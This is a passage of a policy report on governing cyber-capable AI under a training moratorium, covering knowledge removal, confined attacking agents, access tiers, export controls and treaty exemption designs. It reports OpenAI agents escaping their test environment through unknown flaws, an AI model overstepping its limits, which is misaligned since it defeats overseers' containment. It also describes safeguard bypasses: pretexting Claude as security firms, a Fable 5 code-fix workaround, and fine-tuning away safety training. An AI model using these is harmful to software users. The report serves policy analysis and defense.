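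The framework still needs a reliable way to produce the ratings. Experts assigned them by hand and sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows file that stores account passwords. Ratings of how often defenders make a request were especially subjective, and Linder and colleagues recommend basing them on usage data. The framework also applies to each request separately, so an attacker could split a dangerous job into parts that all receive low ratings. The group recommends combining it with controls that assess many requests together.

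Inspectors could use the five dimensions to audit a company's written policy and check a sample of its decisions. They could perhaps also apply the dimensions to the tasks in a training set. But the framework would have no effect on a model that somebody runs privately.

### Removing exploit knowledge

A developer can try to filter exploit knowledge out of a model's training data, or suppress it after training by altering the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it uses to process text. Zhuo and colleagues doubt that either method would work well. They argue that many attacks depend on general reasoning about code, which filtering doesn't remove, and that a model with tools can look up missing facts. Changes to internal representations often fail in situations the developer did not test.

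GPT-6 Astra's results support the first objection. The model often exploited V8 flaws that OpenAI had chosen because they were too recent to appear in its training data. Removing knowledge might work better against simple attacks that models reproduce from memory. Chen and colleagues suspect that path-traversal exploits are among these, but attackers can find many such exploits in public databases.

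Partial removal may also leave attacks profitable, because automated attackers can afford to fail often. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and each success brings in $1,000. An attacker who tries 1,000 systems with a 5% success rate makes $48,000. If removing knowledge cuts the success rate to 1%, the attacker still makes $8,000. In this example, attacks lose money only if the success rate falls below 0.2%.

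Filtering would also be hard to use under a moratorium, because it works best before a model's original training and the draft would ban large new models. A developer could instead alter an existing model or ask for approval to train a small one on filtered data.

Inspectors could read a filter's code and sample what it let through, but they could not easily decide what it should remove, since bug reports, patches and security textbooks all teach something about attack. They would have to test the finished model on real exploit tasks, with tools and access to reference material, because a quiz would be a poor measure of its abilities. Saebo and colleagues point out that WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, relies mainly on multiple-choice questions and does not measure whether a model can carry out an attack.

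### Training attackers in closed ranges

Zhuo and colleagues think that attackers will get capable AI agents whatever developers do to restrict their models. They therefore propose that defenders train attacking agents of their own and keep them confined. Their plan has three parts:

1. Evaluators test each version of an attacking agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run.
2. The agent works only in an audited cyber range, a set of realistic copies of computer systems with no connection to the internet. Tamper-evident logs record every action.
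3. The developer distills the results into patches and regression tests (tests that show whether an old flaw has returned), and uses them to train or supervise agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. The developer releases only these defensive agents.

The proposal is supported by argument, not experiment, but parts of it are plausible. Ranges suit reinforcement learning because software can check whether an attack succeeded. Distillation can pass on a defensive skill, as it did for VulnLLM-R.

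It is less clear that the released agents would be only defensive. A regression test for a security flaw is usually a proof of concept, which for some web applications is already close to an exploit. An agent would learn even more about offense from full records of successful attacks. A developer could reduce this risk by passing on only patches and crash reports, but the defensive agent would then learn less about which flaws attackers can exploit.

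The attacking agent is also a risk in itself. Zhuo and colleagues criticize access controls because even restricted models can leak or be copied, and so can an agent in a range. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to escape their test environment, so a range would need stronger isolation than that environment had.

Under a moratorium, the defensive agent could be small enough to train without approval, as VulnLLM-R was. The attacking agent would probably need the exemption, because a strong attacker would need a frontier base model and possibly a lot of post-training. Governments would therefore be approving offensive training to get a defensive product.

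A moratorium would also weaken the case for taking that risk. Zhuo and colleagues argue that the case holds even if AI progress stalls, because current models already strain existing defenses and sudden advances could follow a quiet period. If governments enforced a halt, large advances would be less likely, though attackers could still specialize the open-weight models they had.

Inspectors could examine the range, its logs and the data the developer passes to the defensive agent. They could also test that agent on exploit tasks. Proving that nobody had copied the attacking agent would be much harder.

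### How easily further training undoes each measure

Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can retrain it, and some defensive measures would fail more easily than others. Refusals are probably the weakest, because the model still has the skill and retraining only has to stop it from refusing. Zhuo and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on a small dataset can break safety training. Anyone can remove tool limits without retraining by running the model in a new scaffold.

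Keeping exploit material out of a model's training data may limit it for somewhat longer. A model that has only learned to suppress what it knows could probably recover that knowledge quickly, while one that never saw the material would have to learn it. Much of the material is public, however, and learning it need not take much computation. Chen and colleagues' exploit training, for example, was far too small for an inspector to notice.

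A narrow training objective is hardest to undo when the base model is weak. Chen and colleagues' training only slightly improved their small model's accuracy in targeting flaws, so retraining a small bug-finder would probably not turn it into a good attacker. The same objective offers much less protection in a frontier model, which already has most of the skill an attacker needs. The defensive agents in Zhuo and colleagues' plan would therefore be safest to release if they were small.

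Developers who keep a model on their own servers can prevent customers from retraining it. The documentation for GPT-5.6-Cyber, for example, lists fine-tuning as unsupported. This protection ends if someone steals or publishes the parameters.

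## Controls on who may use or export exploit tools

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their strongest cyber models this way, and governments have tried for more than a decade to control exploit tools through export law. If such controls worked, an exemption from the moratorium could cover models that are useful for attack, but someone would have to identify each user and find out what that user intended.

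### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and advanced research. Both cover only systems that the user owns or has permission to test. In late November 2026, OpenAI gave each tier the following access.

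| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
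| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key, which protects an account even if someone steals the password. Companies apply through an administrator and may have to describe their security work, while governments apply separately. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve security for others. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval.

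Users also have to make legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors their activity. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request. For GPT-6 Cyber, organizations that use OpenAI's programming interface must also connect from an approved internet address. Customers may not resell or pass on their access, although Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and services.

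These checks give OpenAI better evidence than the unverified stories in the prompts that Saebo and colleagues tested. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign only had to tell Claude that it worked for security companies, whereas under Daybreak it would have had to pass as one. But a state could set up a front company, and an approved employee could abuse the access. OpenAI also presumably cannot directly confirm that a target's owner agreed to a test.

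OpenAI acknowledges that running models with fewer safeguards carries risks, both from misuse and from the models' own behavior. It accepts these risks because it expects attackers to use AI at much greater scale, sometimes without human involvement, and wants defenders to have the strongest tools first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing mainly for the importance of their software. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major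 attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic limited access because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse of the model's cyber skills, and it knew of no other developer that had them. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards. It wanted important software repaired before then.

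A training moratorium could give defenders more time, because some of the companies that Anthropic expected to catch up might be unable to train a comparable model within its limits. The restricted models would then keep their lead longer.

### Who is left out

Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 members Glasswing had after the June expansion would be about 0.1% of that group.

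Independent maintainers are at a particular disadvantage. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, contrasts the few vendors that have early access with independent researchers, mid-sized vendors and maintainers of smaller open-source projects. It adds that the publication ProMarket has asked whether this selective access could be an illegal restraint of trade.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) similarly objects that large companies have the resources to qualify for OpenAI's program, while the maintainers of the open-source code those companies depend on receive the reports that automated tools generate. A maintainer can apply for Daybreak Blue as an individual, but Blue keeps the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. The maintainer may therefore be unable to use the model that found a flaw to check whether the flaw is exploitable.

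The companies have tried to reduce this gap. Anthropic committed $4 million to open-source security organizations and plans to prioritize maintainers of critical projects when it expands Glasswing again. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents the project as a way to get advanced tools to maintainers who lack large budgets and dedicated teams. Projects without access also benefit when a member fixes a flaw in code they share.

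Defenders in most countries have no direct access to Glasswing. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that joined in June, all allies or partners of the United States. A hospital elsewhere depends on vendors in those countries to find flaws and send patches.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks, had to wait until June, about two months after the launch, for full access to Mythos Preview, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

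### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Company programs are voluntary and can change at any time. The closest precedent for a binding rule comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The United States, Russia and most European countries belong to it, but China does not. Members agree on a common control list and apply it through their own laws.

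In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added a control on "intrusion software". To meet the definition, software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a protection such as a sandbox. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs "externally provided instructions". The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

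The members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and "technology" (technical information) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A company selling a system that infects phones would therefore be exporting a controlled item, but a traveler with an infected phone would not.

The control on technical information caused much of the later trouble. To get a flaw fixed, a researcher often has to explain to the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and the same explanation would help someone write the exploit.

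In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, published a draft rule to apply the 2013 wording. Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, and BIS said it would normally refuse one for products with zero-day exploit capabilities. The draft also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, so a company with an international security team might have needed licenses for its internal emails. Google warned that it could need thousands of licenses.

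Similar rules abroad were already discouraging research. In September 2015, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest it had sponsored in Tokyo because of the legal complexity, even though the contest was partly meant to report flaws to manufacturers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts that researchers, bug-bounty platforms and major vendors all objected, and that the United States declined to apply the original wording.

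The United States then returned to the negotiations, and in December 2017 the members narrowed the control. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which reduced the risk of covering defensive products that merely communicate with malware. They also exempted technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

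These exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose, not the content. A researcher can send a description of an exploit technique to a program's maintainer without a license but may need one to sell the same description to a foreign exploit broker.

### The 2021 rules in the United States and the EU

BIS published a new US rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule applies the narrower Wassenaar control but adds a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without a license. The exception has three main limits:

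- It does not cover exports to countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea.
- It excludes most government users in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Many private users in those two countries also need a license, but the rule makes allowances for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.
- It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

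The last limit is the closest to a rule on attack. It works best when the exporter knows the customer, as a consultant selling one expensive tool to one government might. A company with millions of users knows far less about each one, which is partly why OpenAI asks for identity checks and attestations.

The European Union began applying the 2013 control at the end of 2014 and kept the revised version in Regulation 2021/821, its current dual-use law. Article 5 also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter needs permission if the authorities warn that such a product may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. This rule could apply to a new, unlisted type of spyware, but it probably would not apply to a model that writes exploits, because developers do not design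 such models specifically for surveillance.

Happe and colleagues report that critics still blame both the Wassenaar control and the EU regulation for hindering routine work across borders, such as sharing vulnerabilities and running international bug bounties.

### What the definitions catch and miss

The revised control has large gaps when applied to the kinds of tools an exemption might cover. No court has ruled on how it applies to AI models, so the entries for models are an interpretation of the text.

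| Tool | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fuzzer | No | It produces inputs that make a program fail, not intrusion software |
| Script that exploits the server's missing length check | No | It defeats no protection, and the control does not cover finished exploits |
| Exploit that escapes V8's sandbox | No, but technical information for developing it is | The exploit is intrusion software, which the control leaves out |
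| Commercial system for delivering and directing spyware | Yes | This is what the drafters had in mind |
| Open-source exploit toolkit | No | The control exempts published software |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably not | It is a general model, not one designed for exploits |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Possibly | OpenAI trained it partly to develop exploit chains |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on exploits | Probably not, once public | The control exempts published software |

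The phrase "specially designed" is the main problem in applying the control to AI. It worked reasonably well for spyware, because a product that infects phones has few other uses. Developers do not design general models to write exploits, so the control would probably not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench.

Hosted models are another gap in export controls. If a foreign customer asks a hosted model for an exploit, the model stays on the company's servers and the customer receives only the exploit. Read literally, the controls would cover neither the customer's use of the model nor the transfer of the exploit, unless the answer also contained enough technical information to count as controlled technology.

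### The June 2026 letter

The US government tried to close that gap on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

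The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the apparent cause as a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a member of Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

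If Anthropic's account is right, a request to repair code led the government to shut off two models. Officials who control which users get access still have to decide which uses are dangerous, so they face the same difficulty as inspectors who try to classify a model.

Two weeks later, the department exempted a list of named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. DW reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

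Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the export control was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. A moratorium would not remove those alternatives, so access rules would work best for models well ahead of anything an attacker could download.

The letter also interpreted existing law unusually broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the person receives the technology itself, such as source code. Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. Mayer Brown notes that BIS itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export.

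The government could reply that users can train a copy of a model on the model's answers, a process called distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and US rules do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as this kind of export. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the directive on June 23. A treaty could avoid the dispute by stating whether remote access counts as an export.

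No lasting US rule has replaced the letter. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold too high to cover any small exploit-writing model. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November. The new rule restricts chips, including those in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It would make it harder for those companies to train a large new cyber model but would not restrict who uses an existing one.

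### Flaws that governments keep

Many of the governments that issue these licenses also use exploits for espionage, policing and military operations. An agency that finds a zero-day can report it to the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for its own operations.

The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its charter in November 2017, and the National Security Council oversees the process, as Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reports. It has four main steps:

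1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and breaks into foreign networks.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, which state whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it.
3. A board with members from agencies such as the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA discusses the case and votes if it cannot agree. It considers how widely people use the product, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it.
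4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to notify the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reviews the decision every year.

Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can prevent disclosure. For example, agencies sometimes buy exploits under contracts that restrict what they may reveal.

Outsiders can check little about which software vulnerabilities the US government discloses and which it keeps. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that had passed through its internal review in products made or used in the United States. It did not say how many that was or how long it had used them before disclosing them. The government later reported that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023, but it did not report how many it had kept.

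A government that keeps a software flaw secret can also lose control of its exploit. The NSA had used a flaw in Windows for years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the group published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

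If rivals with similar AI models are likely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret becomes riskier for the board and gives less of an advantage. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and former Obama White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel argue that the coming wave of AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. The process relies on meetings between agencies, which would be difficult to hold for thousands of flaws at a time.

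### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that learn of a vulnerability in their network products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. That is usually too little time to finish a patch. The rules encourage, but do not require, independent researchers to report flaws to the state as well.

The rules also generally bar researchers from revealing a flaw before a fix is available, and they prohibit giving undisclosed details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher can therefore report an undisclosed flaw in Windows to Microsoft but cannot share its details with a foreign security company.

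Late in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that software around the world uses. The engineer followed the usual norms of disclosure and reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

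The ministry can use early reports defensively, by warning operators of important networks. But *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces routes by which the reports can also reach organizations connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the reporting rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and neither source shows how often Chinese agencies use flaws reported by companies in their attacks.

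### Why rival states would distrust a defensive exemption

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto an exemption for the other's cyber systems. Each would have to judge whether the other wanted a system to repair software or to collect zero-days. The training run and the search for flaws could look identical in both cases. The difference lies in what the owner does with the findings, which intelligence agencies usually keep secret.

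A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two Anthropic models.

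The order also directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The program, called Gold Eagle, may help organizations decide which flaws to fix first, but experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much.

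The NSA's expertise is a good reason to include it, as is its role in protecting sensitive US government networks. But a Chinese official would see an agency that spies on China getting early access to new models and perhaps to unpatched flaws. The order does not require the NSA to disclose every flaw it learns about this way. The agency has also used the models itself. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June restrictions. An American official would have similar doubts about a Chinese company that had to report flaws in its products to a ministry within two days.

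A promise to disclose most flaws would not be enough to limit how many an agency keeps, because AI increases the total it finds. Suppose an agency used to find 100 flaws a year and kept 30 of them. With an exempt system, it finds 1,000 and keeps 9%. It now discloses a larger share but still keeps 90 flaws, three times as many as before.

Even an agency that reported every flaw it found would have an advantage for a time, because maintainers and users are slow to patch. It could keep a promise to disclose and still exploit the many flaws not yet patched, unless the agreement also banned their use.

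Verifying disclosure would also be difficult. Inspectors can measure a training run without learning about weaknesses in any software. But to prove that it had disclosed every flaw its system found, a government would have to give its rival's inspectors the full list, including unpatched flaws. Public reports are easier to share. The NSA, for example, took credit in 2020 for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft. But such reports cannot show how many other flaws an agency has kept secret.

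## Ways to write an exemption for cyber systems

Neither government could easily check what the other did with the flaws it found, so the wording of a treaty's exemption would matter a lot. Four designs cover most of the options. One is in a published treaty draft. The other three are hypothetical, though people have proposed parts of them for other purposes.

| Design | Rule for security systems | Origin |
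|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Developers may train them at any size without approval | Hypothetical |
| No special treatment | The general FLOP limits apply | MIRI's draft, if the technical body grants no exemption |
| Conditional exemption | Developers may exceed the limits if they declare the training, limit the tools, vet the users and disclose the bugs they find | Hypothetical, built from published proposals |
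| Exploit-training rule | Training a model to write exploits needs approval at any size and can never qualify for an exemption | Hypothetical |

The closest published proposal to a conditional exemption is Zhuo and colleagues' plan to confine attacking agents to audited cyber ranges. An article in the online defense policy magazine War on the Rocks suggests a condition for users, which is that qualified defenders in federal agencies and critical infrastructure get "verified, logged, and auditable access" to full-strength cyber tools. Neither proposal was written for a moratorium.

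### A cyber reasoning system that calls an existing model

All four designs limit only training, so they would allow a system like those in the AI Cyber Challenge as long as it only calls an existing model. The exploit-training rule would not apply even if the system writes exploits, because nobody trains it to do so.

An inspector would only have to confirm that the parameters stay the same, for example by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model before and after. Similarly, the draft's monitoring of large clusters would first check whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Reinforcement learning could make the two harder to tell apart, because a model in training spends much of its time generating attempts, as it does in ordinary use.

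A party could cheat by saving a cyber reasoning system's records and training on them later. The records include vulnerable programs, the system's attempts to trigger their flaws, and automatic verdicts on whether each attempt worked, which are what a developer needs to train a model to write exploits. A training run on a few thousand such records could be far too small for anyone to notice.

Governments that adopted a conditional exemption might be tempted to extend its conditions to systems that consist of a scaffold built around a model. Inspectors would then have to examine the tools and users of every security team that had built one. This would restrict defenders more than MIRI's draft would, without stopping any training.

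### A small bug locator

Specializing a 3-billion-parameter model like the largest Antares would usually take far less than 10^22 FLOP. Under either a full exemption or no special treatment, a developer could do this without breaking any rule, and no inspector would see the run. The conditional exemption would change nothing, because a developer has no reason to accept conditions for a run that needs no approval.

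The exploit-training rule is the only design that would require an inspection. To confirm that the model had learned only to locate bugs, an inspector would need the training data and the reward code. But a developer could finish the run before any inspector heard of it, or show the inspector a bug locator and train it on exploits the following week. In principle, the rule would cover even the developer who retrained a smaller Antares model on a desktop machine.

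Much of this effort would go into small models that would probably be poor at attacking systems even after exploit training. The rule would be more practical if it covered only models that a company sells or publishes. Inspectors could then test the finished model and ask for its training records. Law-abiding companies would probably comply, but the rule would not cover a criminal group's private model.

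### A large model post-trained on exploits

The designs differ most for large models. If the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example were post-trained on 100 billion tokens of exploit work, the run would take at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI's draft would require approval for it but not ban it.

| Design | What the developer may do | What an inspector would have to see | How a party could cheat |
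|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Run it without approval, and train larger models too | Enough of the data to confirm a security purpose | Add security tasks to a general model and declare it exempt |
| No special treatment | Run it if the American and Chinese inspectors both approve, but not exceed 10^23 FLOP | Code, data and chip use | Split the run into parts below 10^22 FLOP |
| Conditional exemption | Run it, or a larger one, under the four conditions | Code, data and chip use, plus tools, users and a register of bugs | Run a second copy elsewhere, or leave the best bugs off the register |
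| Exploit-training rule | Run it with approval, but never exceed 10^23 FLOP | Code, data and chip use, with a judgment on what counts as an exploit | Describe exploits as proofs of concept for testing patches |

A full exemption would be very hard to confine to security. Cisco used 5 billion tokens of security text for Foundation-Sec-8B, which would be only 0.05% of a 10-trillion-token run for a new base model. A developer who used the exemption to build a new base model would therefore have to train it mostly on ordinary text and code, which would produce a general model. If inspectors objected to the general data, the exemption would be useless for new base models.

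If cyber systems received no special treatment, inspectors would not need to decide what counts as a security system. The draft also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A company that exceeded those limits could not excuse itself by saying it was only training a system to find bugs.

The draft's definition of a training run leaves room for evasion because it doesn't make clear whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could divide 6 × 10^22 FLOP into seven runs of about 8.6 × 10^21, each below the reporting threshold. Changing the definition to count all post-training of a model together could fix this, though inspectors would still have to discover the separate runs.

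Inspecting exploit training could spread knowledge of unpatched flaws. The draft requires developers to give inspectors access to all the training data, and its technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. If the data included unpatched flaws, each government would be showing the other how to break into software that both use. Inspectors could remember what they had read even though they could not take data out of the building. The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website offered more protection, because its inspection agency would have shared such information only if it found a violation.

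A treaty could avoid most of this problem by limiting exploit training to vulnerabilities that already have a public fix. Cisco's exploit model and the ExploitGym benchmark both used known vulnerabilities, so developers could still train and test on realistic material. But a model might find new flaws during training, and those would need separate protection.

The conditional exemption would give inspectors the most to check, and the declared training run might be the easiest part to verify. At two bytes per parameter, the finished model is about 200 GB and fits on a portable drive. A party could keep one copy in the declared facility, with limited tools and vetted users, while its intelligence service ran another copy with no limits. Article IX of the draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. They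 might notice a missing copy or an unexplained user, but a government would have to accept its rival's staff inside one of its most sensitive projects.

The duty to disclose bugs would be easier to verify if developers published a fingerprint of each bug they found, as Anthropic does, and revealed the details once a patch was available. Inspectors could then see how long each bug stayed secret without learning what it was. They would need the system's logs to find any bug whose fingerprint the developer hadn't published.

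The exploit-training rule would restrict a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on exploits, but not a frontier company whose model, like Claude Opus 5, picked up the same skill without being directly trained on it. The Wassenaar control probably misses general models for a similar reason. Still, the rule would cover exploit training that FLOP limits miss, since useful training of this kind can take very little compute.

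### The argument against restricting cyber AI

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*, published in July 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the best case for leaving cyber models alone. He points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have far more chips and can check their software before releasing it. Defenders are also already losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly. Skilled and well-funded attackers can break into almost any organization with traditional methods, so AI adds less to their abilities.

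Saxe also thinks restrictions mostly fail to stop attackers. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their safety training and fine-tune them for attacks. He expects attackers to avoid closed models, where company staff can watch them and block their accounts. He would therefore make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He would also have American companies release stronger open-weight models, because he thinks Chinese-controlled models running commands on the West's servers would be a greater danger.

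This reasoning supports a broad exemption from a moratorium. Attackers would keep every open-weight model released before the moratorium, and criminals would ignore limits on further training while law-abiding defenders obeyed them. If defenders can adopt new models faster, a moratorium would block the improvements that help them most.

Some of Saxe's premises have weakened or would not hold under a moratorium. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did rely on a closed model, Claude. He also wrote that AI had mostly improved existing methods of attack, but four months later Google found the autonomous exploit_agent framework. His doubt that the United States and China can cooperate is an objection to any moratorium. If the two governments enforced one, stronger open-weight models would stop appearing, and restrictions on the best closed models would no longer become pointless within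 months.

Much of what Saxe wants defenders to do would also need no exemption. He says attackers get into most networks through exposed administrator portals, missing multi-factor authentication, outdated software and excessive user permissions. Organizations could fix these weaknesses with existing models, and often without AI.

The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and patching bugs improves security more than dividing users into access tiers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that access rules can concentrate power, and that countries afraid of losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. That concern would also apply to a moratorium in which two governments could veto every exemption.

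The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does not recommend particular policies. It does warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security, because defenders and attackers need many of the same methods, such as automated vulnerability discovery.

Bengio and colleagues also report that underground markets sell ready-made AI attack tools and AI-generated ransomware to people who couldn't build them, and that attackers can run open-weight models where no company can observe them. The group therefore wants safeguards against the uncontrolled spread of offensive capabilities, along with support for open research that strengthens defense. A full exemption would provide no such safeguards. The exploit-training rule could be the kind of overly broad restriction they warn about if it covered the proofs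 of concept that patching systems need.

### Giving defenders earlier access

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes "differential access", in which developers and governments shape who can use advanced cyber AI so as to favor defenders. In one scenario, vetted researchers and open-source developers get a bug-finding agent before its general release. IAPS would promote open access to lower-risk capabilities and manage access to riskier ones.

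*Beyond Glasswing*, by two of these researchers (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), argues that restricted access only buys time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and they think defenders will waste those months without government help. Hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to turn access to a model into a working tool. The paper therefore proposes a program like Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The program would choose which defenders to help first, build tools for them and send engineers to install those tools.

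They acknowledge that restricted access delays useful products, makes companies' claims harder to check and divides organizations into those with the best AI and those without.

A moratorium would lengthen the defenders' head start and make the choice of what to exempt more important. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that developers train models on skills that favor defense, such as patching, sorting bug reports and tracking an organization's equipment. A conditional exemption could prioritize such training, which would address the shortage of patches better than another model that finds bugs would.

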